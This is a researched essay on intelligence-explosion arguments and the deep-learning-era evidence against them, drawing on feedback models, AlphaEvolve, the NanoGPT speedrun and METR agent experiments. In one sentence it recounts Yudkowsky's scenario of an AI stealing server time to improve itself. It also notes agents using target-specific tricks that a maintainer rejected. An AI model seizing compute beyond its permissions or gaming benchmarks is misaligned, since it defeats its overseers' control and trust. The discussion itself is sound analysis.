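# Objections to an intelligence explosion that the deep learning era strengthened

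## The original argument and how AI systems are now made

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but for most of that time no machine could contribute much to AI research. Machines that can do so now exist, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The group, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, judge an explosion possible on evidence that they call preliminary and in places mixed.

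Writers in the 2000s often pictured a program that edits its own source code on ordinary computers. Developers now build the leading AI systems with deep learning, using data and a great deal of computing power ("compute") to tune a large network of adjustable numbers. Progress therefore depends on compute, data, experiments, training runs that last for months, and money. Sceptics had already doubted an intelligence explosion, largely by comparing it with the history of other technologies, and deep learning gave them quantities to measure. It strengthened their objections in the sense that evidence supports them better than it did in 2008, but they remain unproven, and some of the measurements conflict.

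### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, presented the idea of an intelligence explosion in talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He dated the first draft of his paper to April 1963 and an amended version to May 1964, in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later authors date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

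In the passages from the paper collected on organism.earth, Good predicted that such a machine would, more probably than not, arrive within the twentieth century. He expected it to be "ultraparallel", with very many components working at once, even though a computer's pulses might be a million times faster than the brain's, so he did not think the right program on an ordinary computer would be enough.

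Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument contains an implicit repetition in which one system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before. Good did not say how much better, and his conclusion depends on it. If each gain is half the previous one, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same criticism in economic terms. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow fails if ideas become harder to find as research goes on, or if the loop runs short of an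 input that nothing else can replace.

### The program that rewrites itself

Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with coining it. The term covers any process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a particular form in mind, in which a machine reads its own code, writes a better version and runs it. The new version is then better at improving its code.

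In keeping with this picture, the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight. It did not expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to solve the problem. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave examples of changes a system might make to itself, such as more efficient algorithms, more compressed representations and better learning techniques. Such improvements required little besides thought. One participant in a 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias, the blog where much of the early debate took place, wrote that a machine that understood every line of its own code would not need trial and error.

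Yudkowsky was more careful in the same discussion. He expected a sophisticated AI to know what each part of its code did and why that was useful. He conceded that without this insight, the system would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably dominate its development.

The most developed statement of his case is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes.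 It grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared with a delay, and k was above 1 only when those neutrons were included. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky disclaimed any argument by analogy, but the speed of any feedback loop depends on the delay in each round as well as on the gain.

He then described three cases. In the first, k is below 1 and self-improvement fizzles out. Most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for a steady gain in performance, so a system that works on improving itself soon gains almost nothing. In the second, k is slightly above 1. AI systems contribute to a world economy too large for any one of them to dominate, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted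 that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the third case, in which k is well above 1. His main evidence was human evolution, which had produced large gains in intelligence without exponentially longer periods of selection. People had also never been able to use scientific advances to make their own brains larger or faster, but an AI could. In his scenario, the first such system rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on a large number of servers, and improves greatly before it needs any new chip factories.

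### Hanson's objections

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over these questions in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, so that tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. UberTool plans to put such a set of tools through a burst of mutual improvement, keep the results to itself, and emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Such bursts usually run out quickly, he observed, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

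Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team pursuing this idea for years. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. On this view, a single AI mind or a small team of them would face the same obstacle as Engelbart.

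Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it, or changes the structure of the thing doing the work. Better tools did not change the brains of Engelbart's team. Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) argued that a process able to improve other processes should, when turned on itself, either level off or accelerate enormously. Steady progress at a human pace was very unlikely, he argued, because only an exact law of diminishing returns would produce it.

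Readers on Overcoming Bias attacked that claim in particular. One wrote that research confined to a single subject gives only logarithmic returns, and pointed to the growing sums that chip makers had to invest to keep Moore's law going. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked whether an AI that improved its own memory routines might resemble an optimising compiler, which can speed up its own operations without becoming more intelligent. Hanson commented that people can describe anything new as unprecedented or as another instance of something familiar, and that the dispute was over which description to use. He added that in earlier cases, too, growth had opened new channels of growth.

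Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure what they disagreed about. Hanson reasoned from a class of past cases, while Yudkowsky reasoned from a mechanism that no past case contained. Later history favours Hanson on one point, because progress in deep learning includes many modest changes to data, network structure and training settings, much like his thousands of small insights. His inference about small teams is less well supported, because a company that owns enough chips might run a very large community of builders by itself.

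### How a frontier model is made

Two publications reflect a shift towards the view that AI progress comes largely from scale. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the compute. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute reduced the error by about 11 per cent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised this work in 2022, finding that model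 size and the quantity of text should grow in equal proportion, so a larger compute budget also calls for more data.

Scaling laws made progress something a company could plan and buy, and they changed how research is done. Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, begins with experiments. Researchers change the structure of the network, the mixture of training text or the rule that adjusts the network's parameters. They train small models with and without the change, then use the trend to estimate its effect in a far larger run.

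Pre-training comes next and takes most of the calendar time. The developer sets the network's numbers, called weights, to random values and trains it to predict the next word or word fragment in text containing trillions of them. After each batch, the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

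The result continues text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, the developer can use a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. After testing, the developer runs the finished model for customers and its own researchers. The computing power used to run it is called inference compute and is separate from the compute used for training. The model usually works inside additional software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

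Such a model's abilities are stored almost entirely in its weights. The source code that defines and trains the network is short by comparison and contains nothing about chemistry or how to debug a program. Those abilities are spread over billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and researchers can only partly interpret. These systems do not meet Yudkowsky's condition for easy self-rewriting, which is that the system knows what each part of itself is for. To build a much more capable successor, an AI system doing AI research will normally change the data or training method and train again, which takes chips and time however good the idea is.

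Better software still matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides AI progress into two sources. The first is more compute, along with more data. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The second is better software, defined broadly to include algorithms, data quality, post-training and scaffolding. Software progress is commonly measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given level of ability halves. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would have to increase algorithmic efficiency.

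### The feedback model

Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder as it goes on. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applied it to software. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it reads

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how progress scales with effort, and it is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly easy ideas run out. A larger β means that each further doubling of A requires more effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which rises with effort and falls as A increases.

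If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, then E^λ must have grown at the same rate as A^β, so efficiency doubled λ/β times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, and researchers can estimate it from historical data.

If AI systems do all the research, making software twice as efficient to run lets the same chips support twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant unrelated to the k of the reactor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million such researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or word fragments) a day, and on a model's use of about 500,000 tokens for research tasks that would take a person a working day. They assume that systems of expert ability would cost about as much to run as present ones.

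Substituting kA for E makes the growth rate a constant times A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A exactly when λ is larger than β, which is the same condition as r being above 1.

If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Adding millions of AI researchers could still make progress much faster than before, but it would then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call fizzling out. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, as long as r stays above 1 and nothing else runs short. If λ exceeds β by only 0.05, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last, which over several years would look much like ordinary exponential growth. This qualifies Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving process must level off or blow up.

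Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* in 2025. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared its growth with estimated efficiency growth in each field. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies wholly above 1, and language models are the field that matters most here.

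Averaged over the three fields, the central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The pace reaches ten times its starting value, at which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They round this up to nine doublings, which together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

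| Doubling | Length (months) | Time elapsed (months) | Efficiency, against start | Pace, against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2× | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8× | 2.3× |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32× | 3.9× |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128× | 6.6× |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512× | 11.4× |

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. With these numbers, all further doublings, of which there are infinitely many, take less than two months in total, so the equation reaches infinite efficiency at about month 19. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord treats such a point as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality at some earlier date. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but the level of efficiency at which it does so is unknown. For a tenfold acceleration, the equation has to hold across a roughly 400-fold gain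 in efficiency.

The 17-month figure is also sensitive to the inputs. It is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so using the older estimate of 8 months instead of 4.5 raises it to about 30 months. The λ value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves describe as unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the two exponents, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. If r stays at 1.39 and λ falls to 1, the tenfold point moves from 17 months to about 23.

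There are larger doubts about r itself. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as computer vision, which supplied a standard component of language models. If effort in the wider research community grew more slowly than the papers counted, the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025 as the measure of effort. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, and they gave compute about two thirds of the weight. With efficiency growing at 1.1, r was about 0.95, just below the threshold rather than above it. Rising training compute may also have inflated the historical estimates, because some improvements help only in large runs.

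Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. Including those limits could reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill's rough correction for a fixed stock of experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, divides r by three and puts all their estimates below 1. How far research labour can replace that compute is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) obtained opposite answers from two versions of one analysis. The 17-month figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how fast progress would accelerate if ideas were the only scarce input.

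The equation is meant to represent Good's argument about machines that become more intelligent, but in its most direct reading, rising efficiency means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls that outcome an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Cleverer researchers may be worth far more than additional ones, which would make the loop stronger than the equation suggests. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency over the years the data cover, which would make r lower.

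### Software, chips and the whole economy

The equation describes a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought studied this case because sceptics often focus on hardware, asking whether AI systems could design and build better chips quickly enough. A loop that runs on existing chips avoids that question. Each cycle could also be very short, since a company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. The loop's weakness is that experiments, training and running the AI researchers must all share the same fixed stock of chips.

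In a second kind of explosion, AI systems also improve chip technology. Better chips provide more compute for every purpose, which eases the shortage that most threatens the first kind. This second kind is slower, because hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. In July 2026, Tom Davidson and colleagues analysed feedback loops that combine software and hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

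The third kind runs through the whole economy. Capable AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more data centres and data collection, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model because investment can relieve shortages that no algorithm can remove. The loop comes closest to what Yudkowsky took Hanson to expect, with growth spread over many firms and no single system in the lead. It is also the slowest to start, since it depends on sales, construction and investors' willingness to wait.

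The strength of an objection depends on the kind of explosion. A shortage of experimental compute counts most against a software-driven explosion. The time it takes to build factories and power plants matters more for an explosion that includes chip technology, and one that runs through the economy also depends on finding customers who will pay. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress might accelerate only in narrow abilities, such as optimising the code that trains models, while abilities of wider economic value improve at a more ordinary pace. The software loop could then speed up sharply but contribute little to the economic one.

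## How much an AI system can gain by rewriting code

The program imagined in the early debate rewrote its own code and became more intelligent as soon as it ran the new version. A deep learning model's abilities lie in its weights, so rewriting code does not have this immediate effect. If an AI system rewrites its training code so that a model trains in half the time, its developer can train the same model again at half the cost. To get a more able system, the developer needs a larger or better training run, for example by spending the saving on a larger model and more data.

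Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much gains in algorithmic efficiency raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of ability that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They assume that a gain in efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in training compute. On their estimate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.07 points and a doubling adds 4.5. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Efficiency would have to double three or four times to produce that difference by itself.

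Sceptics doubt that rewriting code can produce many such doublings. Training code is short, and developers who pay for every hour of chip time have already worked hard to make it fast.

### Ceilings and unimproved parts

Some parts of the training process leave little room for improvement. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The chip has a maximum speed, and a kernel that runs at 50 per cent of it can at most double in speed, however good the programmer. Cunningham and colleagues contrast such cases with algorithms whose efficiency has already risen by orders of magnitude and may keep rising.

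Gains can also stop because other parts of the process stay as they were. Suppose that training depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2. Each process then uses half a unit of compute, for a total of one unit, and A is 1. If an AI system improves A₂ without limit while A₁ stays at 2, the compute used by the second process falls towards zero, but the first still uses half a unit, so A can never rise above 2.

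| A₂ (with A₁ fixed at 2) | Overall efficiency A | Overall gain from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.17% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.02% |
| unlimited | 2.00 | 0 |

Under Amdahl's law, a fifty-fold improvement in a process that makes up half the work does not quite double the efficiency of the whole. If that process can only double in speed, the whole improves by a third. In a feedback loop, the same proportional improvement in the code therefore improves the next model less and less. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls unless AI systems begin to improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with the code that runs finished models, and least with the design of new network architectures.

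### AlphaEvolve

An early industrial case fits the arithmetic closely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which two of the company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the system builds further changes on the most promising ones. When Google used AlphaEvolve on Gemini's own training, it found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made an important kernel 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent.

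A 23 per cent increase in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent. If that cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel had accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total, and eliminating its running time entirely would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, up to 32.5 per cent faster. Its scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. At Google's scale such savings are worth a great deal of money, and Google DeepMind says that kernel work that once took experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. But by the conversion above, a 1 per cent saving corresponds to less than a tenth of an ECI point.

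An AI system can gain more by rewriting code that people have tuned less. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its models, according to Google Cloud, which promotes AlphaEvolve to business customers.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a longer record of how much people and AI systems can gain from the same training code. Contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model starts at 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a fixed error in predicting text it has not seen. Contributors may change the architecture, the training method and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

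In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified every record in the contest by the depth of the ideas behind it. Ideas rated shallow or moderate accounted for a factor of about 21 out of the 31-fold speedup. One contributor made training 30 per cent faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Deeper ideas appeared throughout the contest. The best known is Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, which cut training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

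Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, together with a human contributor. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) estimate in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that two of these records brought gains of about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. In another, the agent found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but they looked much like recent human ones, and four cases are too few to tell the two groups apart. The teams did not disclose how much computing power their agents used, and nobody knows how many failed attempts came first or how closely people directed the work.

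### What agents gained for a given budget

To get a cleaner comparison, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun itself and published the results in July as *Expenditure Horizon*. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people on budgets below the horizon and worse on budgets above it.

The team estimated the cost of human-made improvements. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8 per cent, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. A language model estimated the effort behind the other records from their code and discussions. Its estimates tended to be too low, so the team scaled them up to match the contributors' recollections, which gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR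 rounded to $2,500.

Six models then worked as agents, starting from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments. Running times vary by chance, so the team tested each claimed improvement at least 40 times. These tests confirmed none of the improvements from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four models had expenditure horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

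The older models levelled off almost at once. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after spending thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount, so each extra dollar added less. A horizon of $3,300 is therefore the point at which people become cheaper than the agent, though the agent may still find improvements beyond it.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work and would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas. These ideas produced some 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, so the useful gains were about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent had found by timing each step of training. He rejected tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as stopping at the first check where the error reached the required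 level. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

People working on the same code needed about the same effort for each further 1 per cent improvement as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the feedback model, this corresponds to a β close to zero, meaning that ideas were hardly becoming harder to find, although METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The agents' small gains on this task are therefore due more to their own limits than to a lack of improvements to find.

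The dollar figures are rough. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, while the estimate for people leaves out computing. Each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. METR thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful experiments, but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the largest gain. The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people can find a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The experiment tested only agents working alone. A person and an agent working together might do much better than either alone, though an earlier METR study found that AI assistance can slow experienced programmers down.

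### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation of why agents start fast and then fade. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree and an agent to a robot that picks quickly but cannot reach the higher branches. People pick more slowly and can reach every branch. If s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

share of apples left = s · e^(−a−h) + (1 − s) · e^(−h)

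Here h is the amount of searching people do multiplied by how fast they find apples, and a is the same product for agents. Agents' work reduces only the term for the low apples.

If s = 0.3 and people have done nothing yet, at least 70 per cent of the apples stay on the tree however long the agent searches. Once it has cleared the low branches, running it again adds nothing, so two agents are not worth two people, even if one agent matched one person at the start. If people have already found half of the apples at every height, the agent can add at most 15 per cent of the original apples instead of 30, which leaves 35 per cent on the tree instead of 70. One would expect roughly a similar drop in the agent's gain on code as heavily tuned as the 78th record, which already included at least one improvement from an agent.

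After the agent has finished, people still find the same fraction of the remaining apples for each unit of effort. Each new generation of agents in the apple-picking model moves progress forward once, and the pace then returns to what people can sustain, whereas in the feedback model more capable AI raises the rate of progress for as long as it works on research. Cunningham and Shetty put the jump available in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they describe the evidence as loose.

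Their examples include autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over about two days, an agent tried roughly 700 changes to his hand-tuned code for training small models. It kept around 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy called them real improvements that he had missed, but did not consider them novel research.

The model allows for an intelligence explosion. A more capable generation of agents can find improvements that earlier agents could not, and these may make the next generation more capable still. The process sustains itself if each generation, without human help, improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' present ability, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty guess that pre-training has relatively few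 easy ones, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at scale, and that prompting and the software around an AI model have more. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the help agents give to human researchers. It also leaves out the new easy improvements that each human discovery may create.

### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest published gains come from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4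 times.

The rise from 3 to 52 on an unchanged task is good evidence that newer models are much better at searching for faster code. But the figure of 52 can't be carried over to training a frontier model, because the test code must be poorly tuned at the start if a person can make it four times faster within a working day. In the speedrun, two working days yield a gain of about 1 per cent. The human comparison also stops at eight hours, and METR's work suggests that people overtake agents when both have more time and money. Anthropic fixes the goal and the checks in advance, whereas a researcher working on a frontier model must also decide what to improve. If the checks work as intended, the faster code produces an equivalent small model in less computing time, which is the kind of gain this objection already allows.

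### Whether small gains add up

Those who expect more from AI-written improvements can point out that progress in this field has come largely from small steps. From the 19th speedrun record onwards, contributors cut training time by 57 per cent, and no single change contributed more than 8 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. About 660 successive improvements of 1 per cent would have the same effect.

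Part of that fall came from sources that have a limit. METR traces the figure to the economist Parker Whitfill, who estimated a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, while Hans Gundlach, a researcher on algorithmic progress, estimated that cost fell about 75-fold. Both found that the number of arithmetic operations needed had fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 over seven years. On Whitfill's figures, a further factor of roughly 20 must have come from making the same chips work faster, for example by using less precise numbers. A chip's peak speed limits how often developers can repeat such gains. Any limit on reducing the number of operations is harder to identify, and such reductions usually require changes to the architecture or the training method.

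Compounding alone would also be slow at the present rate. If each new model improved efficiency by another 1.5 per cent, efficiency would double after about 47 models. The argument for acceleration therefore depends on each model finding larger gains than the last. There is some evidence that this is happening, since Opus 4.1 found no gain in the speedrun that held up and Opus 4.8 found one of 1.5 per cent. Two models from one company do not establish a trend, but they make it risky to treat the results of July 2026 as a lasting limit.

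Anthropic also argues from the history of the field that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that in between developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Agents are already good at such work. The speedrun partly supports this view, because shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the improvement, but many of those ideas came from existing work. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. METR estimates that an invented change took about eight times as much effort as a copied one for each 1 per cent of improvement. An AI system that knows the literature could do much of the copying and adapting, but other researchers had to produce that literature first.

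An AI system can do more than tune existing code. AlphaEvolve designed parts of a new optimisation procedure, which found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the best earlier method for that case, from 1969. Agents that find better architectures or training methods would be working where larger gains are possible, and might improve the parts that would otherwise hold the rest back. In a METR note on their economic models, Whitfill and Cunningham say an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, one being that AI's abilities may help with only some algorithms. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

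AlphaEvolve's successes could be tested quickly and cheaply, unlike many changes to a frontier model. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they learn how well a new pre-training method works on a frontier model, because a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

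## Algorithmic improvements that pay off only in larger training runs

A change can also do little for a small model and a great deal for a large one. An improvement is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Many past improvements to pre-training were scale-dependent, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI researchers could therefore keep discovering better methods that they have too few chips to exploit. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve come from years when training runs grew about fourfold a year, so they may include gains that would not have appeared without the extra compute.

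### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of ability and track how much compute a model needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They also described an earlier survey by Katja Grace, which covered several decades of progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. In many of these fields, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Grace regarded these figures as optimistic, partly because fast-improving fields attract more attention.

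For language models, researchers usually work backwards from records of past models. Let C be an index of ability that would rise in step with training compute T if algorithms never changed. The usual model is then

C = A · T

and algorithmic efficiency A is C/T, the part of the rise in ability that growth in compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technical progress as the growth in output left over after they account for labour and capital. A residual of this kind also contains any errors in the model. The formula assumes that a better algorithm multiplies ability by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one.

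Anson Ho and colleagues applied a method of this kind to hundreds of language models in 2024. They estimated that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold. By their estimate, efficiency doubled every 8 months, which is growth of nearly 3 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

In 2025 Whitfill argued that this estimate was too high. Models trained with more compute also tended to be more efficient, so the two influences are hard to separate in historical data. His correction may reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would leave a gain of roughly 2 times a year. Later that year Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated 3.5 times a year for the whole development process, including post-training. In February 2026 Ho published an estimate of about 10 times a year for the whole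 process.

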